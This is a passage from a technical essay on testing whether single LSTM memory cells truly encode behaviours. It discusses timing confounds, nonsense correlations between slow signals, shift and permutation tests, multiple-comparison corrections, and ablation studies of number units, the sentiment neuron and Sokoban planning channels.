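Erasing the LSTM's memory lowers its performance by 28 points, but supplying the step number alone recovers most of that loss. All three networks that receive the step number but have no memory come within about 3 to 5 points of the intact LSTM. It is still unclear whether the remaining gap reflects memory of the map or just better timekeeping.

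A linear probe confirmed that the trained LSTM's hidden state encodes the step number, predicting it with an R² of 0.84. The R² was already 0.52 before training, which fits with the success of Deverett and colleagues' frozen LSTM. The probe could predict practically nothing from the agent's view alone or from an LSTM with its state erased.

Reveron-Fonseca argues that a network without a clock can't estimate value properly, because the same view is worth much more early in the episode than late. A clock might also help the agent search, for example by letting it walk straight at first and turn more often later. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one small task, whose reward depends on time. The clock might matter less if the reward stayed constant.

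A cell that looks like task memory may only be counting steps. Suppose the ball usually comes into view around step 5. A cell that switches on at step 5 in every episode would then score well on a step filter for "has seen the ball", even though it would also switch on if the ball never appeared. Gradient filters have the same problem with any quantity that builds up over an episode.

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied robots that have to pick up and put down a cube a given number of times and then press a button. These robots remember the past through stored camera frames, not an LSTM. In the demonstrations they learned from, elapsed time alone correctly predicted the number of completed repetitions at 89 per cent of steps. A memory cell that counted steps would therefore look much like one that counted repetitions.

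To separate elapsed time from the number of repetitions, Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds, which added time but no repetitions. Success fell from 47 episodes out of 50 to 16, and in nearly all of the failures the robot pressed the button too early, as if it had counted the pauses as work. When the robot paused without storing the frames from the pauses in its memory, success returned to within three episodes of the original level. The failures therefore came from the robot's memory of the pauses rather than the pauses themselves.

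The same test would work on a single memory cell. The cell's value should stay level while the robot waits if it counts repetitions, and keep climbing if it counts steps. Holding the whole cell state fixed during the pause would correspond to keeping the frames out of memory. This would show whether any later mistakes come from the LSTM or from the interruption.

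## How often would a filter find a match by chance?

Some cells pass a filter by chance, even though they have nothing to do with the behaviour. If a filter wrongly passes 1 per cent of such cells, then about five will pass on average in a layer of 512 unrelated cells. If the cells are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4 per cent. Finding three flag cells in such a layer would be fewer than the average expected by chance.

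The average number of false matches stays at five even if the cells are not independent, but the false matches tend to come in clusters. The values of memory cells in one layer often change together, because the cells receive the same inputs and affect one another's gates. Twenty cells that match the same label are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since all 20 matches may result from a single coincidence.

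Searching the same layer for 20 behaviours, and accepting cells that fall as well as cells that rise, takes 20,480 tests and produces about 205 false matches. The count is higher if the researcher also tried several settings. For example, five thresholds and three delays give each cell 15 chances to match each label. Similar thresholds give similar scores, so the false-match rate rises by less than a factor of 15, but a reader who sees only the best setting can't tell by how much. Choosing which episode to plot also raises the chance of a false match. If an unrelated cell looks convincing in one episode out of ten, a researcher who looks through 20 episodes has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one in which it does.

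### Why slow signals match so often

These figures assume the 1 per cent rate is accurate. If a researcher uses an ordinary significance test to set that rate, the actual rate will usually be much higher, because such tests treat every step as an independent observation, while a memory cell's value at each step largely repeats the previous one.

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule called matches between unrelated, slowly changing signals "nonsense correlations". His example was an apparent link between death rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted over 200 trials, along with an unrelated label that switched on or off every 50 to 70 trials. In all 1,000 simulations, the neurons predicted the label according to a standard test. The label switched only a few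 times, so some neuron usually happened to drift at about the right times.

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) showed the same effect in real recordings. It compared the firing rates of 40,010 mouse neurons with the price of Bitcoin at the time of each recording. At the usual 5 per cent level, 70.5 per cent of the neurons correlated significantly with the price, but only 4.9 per cent correlated with a series of random numbers. Removing the slow trends from the price greatly reduced the number of matches.

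A standard formula estimates how many independent observations two slow signals are worth. If n is the number of steps, and a and b are the correlations of each signal with itself one step earlier, then:

```
effective steps = n · (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)
```

With 1,000 steps and a = b = 0.99, the answer is about ten. Memory cells can easily change this slowly. A leaky memory has a step-to-step correlation of 0.99 if its forget gate stays at 0.99 and its input is random at every step. The label of a behaviour has the same correlation if the behaviour and the gaps between its occurrences both last 200 steps on average, and the label is equally likely to switch at any step.

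The table shows how this affects a search. Its last column gives the strongest correlation with the label, ignoring sign, that a search would typically find among 512 cells unrelated to the label and to one another.

| Step-to-step correlation of both signals | Effective steps out of 1,000 | Correlation needed for p = 0.05 in one test | Typical best of 512 unrelated cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
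| 0.9 | 105 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

A correlation of 0.86 would look like a discovery in most papers. The problem arises only when both signals change slowly. If either a or b is zero, the formula returns all n steps, which is why Meijer's random numbers did not cause this problem.

In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) trace the formula to work by Bartlett in 1935. The formula assumes that the two signals are unrelated and that each one's correlation with its own past shrinks by a constant factor per step. Ramps and oscillations don't follow this pattern, so the formula is only a rough guide for them. Afyouni and colleagues developed a more general correction and tested it on brain scans. They compared one brain region in one person with 114 regions in another, where any match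 has to be a coincidence. The ordinary test found 40 significant correlations and the corrected test found three, about as many as a 5 per cent error rate allows.

### Chance tests that keep the signals slow

A researcher can measure how well the cell matches labels known to be wrong, instead of correcting the number of steps. These labels have to change as slowly as the real ones. When Meijer shuffled the prices minute by minute, which destroys their slow trends, 41.5 per cent of neurons still passed.

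A circular-shift test keeps the labels in order:

1. Compute the cell's match score with the real labels.
2. Slide the labels along the recording by a random number of steps, moving whatever runs off the end to the start.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N shifted scores.
4. Count the shifted scores that are at least as good as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

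The weakness of a circular shift is that it joins the end of the recording to the start. If the signals have drifted during the recording, this creates a jump that no real recording would contain. The jump tends to make the shifted scores worse, so the real score looks better than it should. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts produced many false positives. Yuan and Shou (2024) reduced the jump in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, but the test still exceeded its 5 per cent error rate on some of their simulated signals.

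The linear shift test avoids the seam by discarding data. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, drops N steps from each end of one signal and compares the rest with the other signal at every shift from −N to N. If the unshifted match is better than all the others, the p-value is at most 1/(N + 1), so N = 19 is enough for the 5 per cent level.

If the signals are unrelated, the real alignment has at most a 1 in N + 1 chance of being a peak, meaning that it scores higher than every other alignment within N steps. Two peaks can't lie within N steps of each other, because each would have to score higher than the other. Any N + 1 alignments in a row therefore contain at most one peak, and the real alignment is no more likely to be a peak than any other. The bound is higher than 1/(2N + 1), although the real alignment is one of 2N + 1, because neighbouring shifts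 give nearly the same score and so don't count as separate attempts.

In simulations with 300 steps, this test wrongly linked unrelated signals in 10 of 1,000 cases and detected a real link in 869 of 1,000. It requires one of the signals to be stationary, meaning its statistical pattern doesn't depend on the time since the recording began. Signals recorded over a long text may come close to this, but those from an agent's memory cells usually don't, because the cells start each episode from the same state.

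For agents, it is better to swap labels between episodes. The researcher scores each episode's cell trace against its own labels, adds up the scores, and compares the total with totals from traces paired with other episodes' labels. Harris calls this session permutation and recommends at least five sessions, which give 120 ways to pair traces with label sets. Neuroscientists may struggle to record that many sessions under identical conditions, but a simulator can produce thousands of episodes. If episodes differ in length, the researcher first has to cut them to a common length.

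Another advantage of swapping is that every label keeps its place within the episode. A cell that only counts steps and switches on at step 5 would match another episode's labels about as well as its own, so it would fail the test. A circular shift moves the labels to other times, where the cell no longer matches them, so the cell would probably pass.

When Meijer applied these last two methods to the Bitcoin prices, the share of matching neurons fell to about the expected 5 per cent. It was 4.2 per cent with the linear shift test and 5.6 per cent with a version of session permutation that used prices from other dates.

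Harris found that the most reliable method was to let the experimenter decide at random when events happen. In Conrad and colleagues' drone experiments, for example, a researcher could draw the times of the supervisor's interventions from a known random rule. Drawing new times from the same rule gives as many false labels as needed, and they change as slowly as the real ones. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, recommends randomising everything possible, including every stimulus, interval and reward. Randomising event times doesn't work for labels such as "turning left", because the agent decides when to turn.

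### Testing the best of many cells

A valid p-value for one cell is not enough evidence of a match if that cell is the best of 512. If a researcher compares each cell with 100 shuffled versions, as in the 99th-percentile rule described earlier, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A cell unrelated to the filter has that chance of scoring higher than all its shuffled versions, so about five of 512 unrelated cells will do so. We would therefore expect the best cell to score higher than all its shuffled versions even if no cell were related to the filter.

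The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match among 512 cells to at most 5 per cent, each cell needs a p-value of at most 0.05/512, or about 0.0001. That takes at least 10,239 shuffles per cell, or 409,599 per test when correcting for all 20,480 tests. A short recording may not have enough distinct circular shifts. With 1,000 steps there are only 999, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

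The researcher needs far fewer shifts if they record only the best score from each one. For each shift, they slide the labels, score all 512 cells against them, and keep the highest score. After 100 shifts, they have 100 best scores that arose by chance. If the real best score beats them all, the p-value for the whole search is 1/101. One hundred shifts can support a claim about the best cell only if each shift repeats the whole search. This method also accounts for cells whose activations are correlated, which Bonferroni doesn't.

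Repeating the whole search means including every threshold, delay and sign the researcher tried. Yuan and Shou warn against choosing the delay from the same data used for the test. The delay must come from elsewhere, or the test must account for every delay tried. Correlation works better than the difference of means because the scores also need a common scale. Slow labels produce the highest scores by chance, so pooling all 20 labels would make the cutoff too high for the faster ones. A fairer method is to run the procedure separately for each label and then apply a Bonferroni correction to the 20 results, which requires at least 399 shifts per label.

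A researcher who wants a list of promising cells and can accept some false matches can instead control the false-discovery rate, the average share of false matches in the list. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/512. Keeping that cell and every cell before it holds the rate to 5 per cent. For the tenth cell, the threshold is about 0.001. With only 100 shuffles per cell, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the procedure keeps either no cells or at least 102.

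None of these corrections can fix incorrect p-values. After a Bonferroni correction, 34.7 per cent of Meijer's neurons still matched the Bitcoin price. False-discovery control removed every match when it was applied to p-values from the linear shift test.

### New episodes and new networks

Another way to deal with selection is to choose the cells, thresholds and delays on some episodes and report scores only from other episodes. Brain imaging researchers had a heated dispute over studies that skipped this step. Discover reported that Vul and colleagues accused much of one research field of a "non-independence error". The studies had picked out brain areas for their high correlations and then reported those same correlations as results.

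If the best of 512 unrelated cells has a correlation of 0.86 on the episodes used to choose it, its correlation on new episodes will be zero on average. But if the new episodes also amount to only ten effective steps, the correlation could easily be 0.3 or −0.3 by chance. The held-out set therefore needs many separate occurrences of the behaviour.

The held-out data also has to consist of whole episodes. Harris tested cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of a recording and scores it on the rest. When the held-out time points were chosen at random, neurons unrelated to the label appeared to predict it in every simulation, because each held-out point had close neighbours in the fitted data. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials still gave false positives in 54 per cent of simulations for the on/off label and 92 per cent for a label that drifted.

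Running the same filter on untrained networks shows how many matches the architecture and inputs produce without any learning. The number may be substantial, since even the frozen random LSTM in the timing task kept enough information for an agent to use. But this test can also underestimate chance matches in a trained network, because training can slow the cells down, and slower cells can produce more strong matches by chance. An untrained network's forget gates typically start near 0.5, unless the designer sets them higher. With random inputs, such a cell has a step-to-step correlation of about 0.5, so comparing it with a slow label over 1,000 steps provides only as much evidence as about 340 independent steps. If training raises the cell's correlation to 0.99, that figure drops to ten.

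Retraining the network from new random starting weights shows whether a finding recurs. Cell 77 in one network does not correspond to cell 77 in another, so the researcher has to repeat the whole search in each network and compare the best held-out scores. Even then, a match may recur because every network received the same inputs.

### The snow cell

Hydrologists who use LSTMs to predict river flow from the weather have faced this problem of shared inputs. In cold regions, a river's spring flow depends on snow that fell months earlier, so keeping track of snow would help a network predict the flow, even if its training data don't include the amount on the ground.

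In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained a separate LSTM with ten cells for each of two river basins. Each prediction used the previous 365 days of precipitation, temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure. They then correlated the cells with the water stored in snow, in the upper soil and deeper underground, using values from an established hydrological model because they had no measurements. In the snowy basin, several cells correlated strongly with the snow. Kratzert and colleagues displayed only absolute correlations above 0.5, then chose cell 4, which correlated best with snow, and plotted it for a single 365-day period.

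Seasonality is a bigger problem here than the number of tests, since ten cells and three quantities make only 30 comparisons per basin. Snow builds up and melts once a year, and the network's temperature and radiation inputs also have a yearly cycle. In a simplified example, the snow and a cell are two yearly sine waves. If one lags the other by d days, their correlation is cos(2πd/365), which is 0.87 for a lag of 30 days. A cell with a random lag has a two-in-three chance of a correlation above 0.5 in size. With ten such cells, the chance that at least one has a correlation above 0.9 in size is 97 per cent, even though none of them stores information about snow.

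Kratzert and colleagues averaged each correlation over about 13 years of test data, but this doesn't remove the problem. They used one 365-day sample for each day, so neighbouring samples share 364 days, and the test period contains only about 13 winters. A purely seasonal cell would match the snow in every winter.

Their next experiment is more convincing. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides a value inside the network among the inputs that led to it. It starts from a baseline, here average weather on every day, and moves to the real weather in 1,000 small steps. At each step it takes the derivative of the cell's final value with respect to each input. An input's contribution is the average of its derivatives multiplied by its difference from the baseline.

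Precipitation made the largest positive contribution to cell 4, while solar radiation made a negative one. The inputs mattered only on days near or below freezing. A store of snow should respond this way, because precipitation adds to it only in the cold and sunshine reduces it. A cell that only followed the seasons would not be expected to respond to precipitation like this. The result is therefore evidence against the seasonal explanation, and it doesn't depend on the correlation used to choose the cell. But Kratzert and colleagues show it for only one period, so it would be worth checking the other winters too.

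Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues give much weaker evidence in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020). They trained an LSTM with 28 hidden units on simulated weather and river flow, then correlated the units with the simulated soil water and snow. They selected units with very high correlations and plotted one for soil water and one for snow, each for a single year. They conclude that the network learns such features by itself, but they don't report the correlations or how the other units behaved. They acknowledge that the agreement is not very high and that the snow unit declines more gradually than the snow. A unit that followed the seasons might well produce similar plots.

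In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained one LSTM with 64 cells on 669 river basins in Great Britain. They fitted linear probes to the whole cell state instead of choosing a best cell. For snow, they fitted a single probe to the 33 basins where more than 5 per cent of precipitation falls as snow. The probe's output had a median correlation of 0.84 with snow depth in a widely used weather data set. They describe this as 84 per cent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to about 71 per cent.

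A probe can combine many cells, so it has more freedom than a single cell to fit a slow signal by accident. Using the same weights for all 33 basins limits that freedom. Lees and colleagues also got similar results from networks with other random starting weights. They ran two further controls, but report the results only for soil moisture. In one, they paired each basin's cell states with the soil moisture of another basin. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days. They refitted the probe each time and obtained these median correlations:

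| Soil depth | Original | Another basin | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The high correlations with another basin show that much of the match comes from seasons and weather that the basins share. Only the difference between the first two columns, about 0.15 at every depth, reflects something specific to a basin.

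The large drops in the refitted probe's performance after the 180-day shift suggest that the cells carry more than seasonal information. If the cells and the soil moisture both followed smooth yearly waves, the probe could reverse its weights and do about as well as before. The shift would be a poor check for a single cell with a fixed reading, because even a purely seasonal cell would match well before the shift and badly after it. No such comparison is available for snow.

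Most of the checks described so far would not expose a cell that only follows the seasons:

| Check | Could a purely seasonal cell still pass as a snow cell? |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni or false-discovery control | Yes, because the correlation is too strong and regular to be an accident |
| Scoring on held-out years | Yes, because every year has the same seasons |
| New starting weights | Yes, because every network receives the same weather |
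| Comparison with untrained networks | Less easily, because their cells also pick up the seasons from the weather |
| Swapping basins on the same dates | No, if the basins have similar seasons |
| Swapping years | No, because it would match other years' snow about as well |

The most direct check is to swap years, which is session permutation with each year as a session. The researcher compares the cell's trace from one winter with the snow from the others. A snow cell should match its own winter best, especially when the snow came unusually early or melted late. Khandelwal and colleagues had 80 simulated test years, which would have been plenty for this check.

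Even this check can't rule out a match caused by the weather of a particular year. A long cold spell preserves snow, but it also raises any cell that only adds up cold days, so such a cell would match the snow of its own winter better than that of other winters. Harris notes that testing for a link beyond a shared influence is much harder when signals change slowly, and that swapping sessions can't test for one. With a trained network, however, the researcher can change the weather inputs. One could keep the temperatures of a snowy winter and replace its precipitation with that of a dry one. A cell that stores snow should then stay low, while a cell that adds up cold days should rise as before.

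## Does a matching cell influence what the network does?

If one memory cell in a drone's LSTM activates at every left turn, and the match passes every test for chance, there are still at least four possible explanations. The cell may help cause the turns, record a turn that has already begun, or reflect something in the camera image, such as an obstacle on the right. Or the cell and the turns may share a cause, such as elapsed time, if the drone always has to turn about 40 steps into its flight.

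Researchers can rarely distinguish these explanations using cell traces alone, so they intervene. In an ablation, they hold the cell at zero or at its mean and check whether the behaviour changes. They can also clamp the cell at the value it normally has during a left turn and check whether the drone turns left more often. Or they can change the drone's situation instead of the cell. They can hide the obstacle at a point when the network should still remember it, or prevent the turn, for example by having a supervisor take over the steering.

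| Why the cell matches | Cell held off | Cell held on | Obstacle hidden | Turn held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps cause the turn | Fewer left turns | More left turns | Stays on if it stores the obstacle | On at the usual time |
| It records the turn | No change | No change | On if the drone still turns | On late, with the turn |
| It repeats the camera image | No change | No change | Off at once | On while the obstacle is in view |
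| It follows elapsed time | No change | No change | On at the usual step | On at the usual step |

Only the first two tests measure influence. The explanations can also overlap, since a cell may repeat the camera image and also cause the turn if the network uses that cell to steer. Holding back the turn relies on the assumption that information about the turn reaches the cell through the drone's sensors. If the command reaches the cell through the hidden state, the cell will activate one step after the command even if the drone never turns.

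The result of an ablation also depends on what value the cell is fixed at and for how long. Setting the value to zero also sets the cell's output to zero, because tanh(0) = 0. Fixing it at its mean still lets the output gate vary what the rest of the network receives. If the researcher fixes the cell for only one step, the input gate can write to it again at the next.

### Number units in a language model

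The strongest evidence that single cells influence behaviour comes from work on grammar. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", a network that predicts the next word has to retain the information that "boy" is singular, although the plural "cars" comes just before the verb. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how this works in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia text. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and counted how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, where guessing would be right half of the time.

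Two units stood out, number 988 and number 776. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10 per cent.

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | Little change |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | Little change | 48.0% |
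| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | Little change | 78.3% |

Removing unit 988 lowers accuracy only when the subject is singular, and removing unit 776 lowers it only when the subject is plural. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such opposite patterns. Picking the two most harmful removals out of 1,300 can't explain drops of 33 and 44 points, because with 600 sentences per condition the sampling error of each accuracy is at most about 2 points.

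The gates show how the units store the subject's number. When a singular subject appears, unit 988 clears its old value and opens its input gate to let in a new one. The forget gate then stays close to 1 and the input gate mostly close to 0, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Both units behave much like the hand-built flag described earlier, except that they mark their number with a negative value. Unit 988's weights to singular verbs are also negative, so its negative value raises the probability of those verbs.

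The gates of the two number units need a signal that a subject's verb has not yet appeared. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure by fitting a linear probe to predict how deeply each word is nested in the grammar. One of the units with a large weight in the probe, number 1150, becomes more active from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even if another verb comes in between. Its connections to the number units' forget gates are strongly positive, at 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average connection, and its connections to their input gates are strongly negative, at 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number units toward keeping their value instead of updating it when new nouns appear.

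The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Removing all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on most kinds of sentence with an intervening noun significantly more than removing random groups of the same size. But the two number units were the only ones whose removal alone consistently brought accuracy close to chance, so removing unit 1150 alone did not. Other units may share control of the gates.

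Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing a single unit never reduced number agreement to chance, so they ranked the units by their individual effects and removed the top ones together. When a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, and every network's accuracy did so within three. Italian adjectives must also match their noun's gender. When a noun of the other gender came between the subject and the adjective, removing three of the 1,300 units cut gender accuracy to 56 per cent for masculine subjects and 52 per cent for feminine ones. In 19 of the 20 networks, the gates of the most influential number unit worked much as they did in the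 English network, so the mechanism wasn't specific to one training run.

The interpretation also predicted a new kind of mistake. If the number units can store only one number at a time, the network should fail when it has to remember two. In "the son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids", for example, it has to remember the number of "son" until "avoids" and the number of "girl" until "loves". Lakretz and colleagues found that when the two subjects differed in number, the Italian network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. This is especially good evidence because these sentences weren't used to find the units.

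### The sentiment neuron

A cell can steer a network without being the only place where the information is stored. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. They found one unit whose value separated positive from negative reviews. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

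They took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. But the result shows only that the other units add little once this one is available, and they could hold copies of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the unit from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier:

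| Units given to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 units, and most did better on the short reviews than the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron is still unusual, because when they deleted units in order of their weight in the classifier, it took about 100 of the remaining units to match the neuron.

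These results don't show whether the network used the neuron when writing text, because Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the separate classifier. Radford and colleagues had earlier tested this by clamping the neuron at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. They print samples but give no success rate, so the experiment is evidence that the neuron influences the text but doesn't measure how reliably. To test how much the network depends on the neuron, one could instead fix it at its mean and count how often a review that starts out negative stays negative.

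The network's memory of a review's sentiment also depends heavily on the review's last words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. One added word barely affected accuracy on the long reviews, but ten words lowered it to about 50 per cent. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

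Later work on transformers has also intervened on sentiment, but by changing combinations of many values instead of one unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single weighted combination captures most of the sentiment across a range of models, and that changing it changes the models' behavior.

### Estimating influence without removing cells

Ablating every cell requires rerunning the network once per cell. The output gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to a cell, takes much less computation because one backward pass gives it for all cells.

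A large output gradient isn't enough, though, because a cell can have a strong connection to the output and a value close to zero. Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, therefore multiply the gradient by the cell's hidden value:

```
contribution of cell j = max(0, wⱼ·hⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, wₖ·hₖ)
```

Here hⱼ is the cell's hidden value and wⱼ is its weight in the score of the chosen action. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden values, so this weight is also the output gradient. Suppose three cells have weights of 2, 0.5 and −1 and hidden values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. Their products are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.5, so they contribute one third, two thirds and nothing. The second cell contributes most, although the first has the largest gradient.

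Lee and colleagues applied this to a robot that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball to the centre. At each step, fewer than 10 per cent of the cells supplied half of the chosen action's score. Some cells contributed to only one action, and others contributed only while the ball was in a particular ring of the maze. The camera shows where the ball is, so the ring-specific cells may just repeat information from the image.

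Lee and colleagues tested whether the robot needed its memory by no longer passing the LSTM's state from one step to the next. The robot could still move the ball inwards, but it took longer to get the ball through the opening when the ball was one ring from the centre than when it was in the outer rings. The cells' timing also suggested that memory matters more near the centre, where some output gates opened more than 20 steps before their cells began to contribute, compared with 10 steps or fewer farther out. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and don't report how much longer the robot took.

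The contribution score can give a cell too much or too little credit. It credits a cell that adds the same amount to the scores of all five actions, although that cell has no effect on the choice, and it gives no credit to a cell that only lowers the scores of competing actions. It can also miss cells that act on other cells' gates. Unit 1150 in the English network, for example, has similar output weights for singular and plural verbs, so those weights would not reveal its apparent role.

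Using the gradient with respect to the cell's value c, instead of its hidden value, creates a further problem because it can underestimate the effect of a large cell value. Suppose a counter has reached 3, its output gate is fully open, and its weight in an action's score is 2. Setting the counter to zero lowers the score by 1.99. But tanh is almost flat at 3, so the gradient multiplied by the value predicts a drop of only 0.06.

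Another approach is to disturb the memory slightly and measure the effect. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) did this with agents that play Atari games using a 256-cell LSTM. At each step, they shrank the whole cell state by 1 per cent and measured the change in the action scores. Such a small change alters each score by roughly 1 per cent of the sum, over all cells, of each cell's value times its output gradient. This measure is therefore close to that of Lee and colleagues, except that positive and negative contributions can cancel.

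In Pong and Breakout, the disturbance had the largest effect just before the ball met the paddle. The agent may need its memory most at that moment, perhaps to judge the ball's speed. But Greydanus and colleagues caution that any disturbance might have its largest effect then. One could check this by making an equally small change to the image features at the same step. Their method also does not measure the effect of individual cells, though the same test would work on one cell at a time.

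*Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* also uses its tests on isolated cells, mentioned earlier for settling times, to predict which cells matter most to the network. These should be the cells whose output changes most when their input jumps or follows a sine wave. The researchers checked this by ablating each cell in four networks with 128 cells each. In the networks for handwritten digits and carbon dioxide levels, removing strongly responding cells tended to do more damage. The pattern was less clear for stock prices, and in a network for protein structure, removing any one cell made little difference. The plots show moving averages over many cells, so they reveal trends but not how reliable the prediction is for a single cell.

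Testing unit 988 this way would miss the influence of unit 1150 on unit 988's gates. A cell can also respond strongly even if the rest of the network gives its output little weight.

### Knockouts after the input has gone

A network may not need the cell that stores a piece of information if the input still contains that information. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, avoid this problem by delaying the network's answer. In one task, a small network is shown a moving block and then receives one to five inputs that contain only zeros before it has to report the block's size, direction and brightness, so it can answer correctly only from memory.

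The networks have 12 recurrent nodes. The researchers measure how much information about a feature such as brightness passes from the input to the output through a given set of nodes and is not available in the remaining nodes. They start with all 12 and repeatedly drop the node whose removal loses the least information. This ranks the nodes without testing all 4,096 possible sets. Then they set groups of nodes to zero after the last informative input and measure accuracy separately for size, direction and brightness.

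Knocking out the nodes ranked highest for one property hurt the network's reporting of that property more than its reporting of the other two. This held on average across 20 networks of each type, including LSTMs, and on a second task with three abstract bits. So the nodes that match a property also help the network report it later. But the knockouts rarely affected only one property, because each property was spread over several nodes and many nodes carried more than one.

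The effect of a knockout also depends on its timing. In LSTMs, information settled within about three steps and then mostly stayed in the same nodes, while in simple recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, it kept moving from node to node. A node in one of these simple networks may therefore matter at one step but not at the next, and a filter for cells with a constant meaning would probably miss such a node.

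### Planned moves in Sokoban

The most detailed recent test of this kind used an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. Earlier work had used linear probes to read an agent's plans from its cell state. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the plans directly from parts of the hidden state. Their network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds one value for each square of the board. In 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means a box or the agent will later move from that square in a certain direction.

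The researchers assigned these labels by inspecting all 96 channels by hand, so they needed a test that didn't depend on their interpretation. They erased what a channel had stored from the previous step, then let the network recompute the channel's value from the image and the other channels. This removes the channel's long-term memory but keeps its values closer to those that occurred in training.

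| Channels erased | Drop in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, and erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage. The larger number of path channels therefore does not by itself explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels' values to make the agent choose a different move. Changing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, and changing those for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2 per cent. They attribute the lower figure to moments when the agent is pushing a box, since its own movement channels don't affect its choice then. Changing four channels that hold the agent's next move worked in 99.7 per cent of cases, which is less surprising because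 these channels feed directly into the final choice.

Interventions based on linear probes had worked in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes but only 20.7 per cent for the agent. The researchers explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A step or gradient filter can also pick out such channels, since a channel that follows a move can score as high as one that drives it.

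They then tested how the channels work together. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one within a couple of steps, because the channels for different directions suppress each other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also found connections that extend a planned path one square at a time. Making these connections 1.4 times as strong enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. This would be hard to explain if the channels only reflected decisions made elsewhere.

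### When ablation misses a role or exaggerates one

A cell can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because other cells may take over. The English network could always match a verb to a subject directly before it, and removing any single unit had little effect on this. The subject's grammatical number still had to be stored somewhere, and Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units that track the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on these sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

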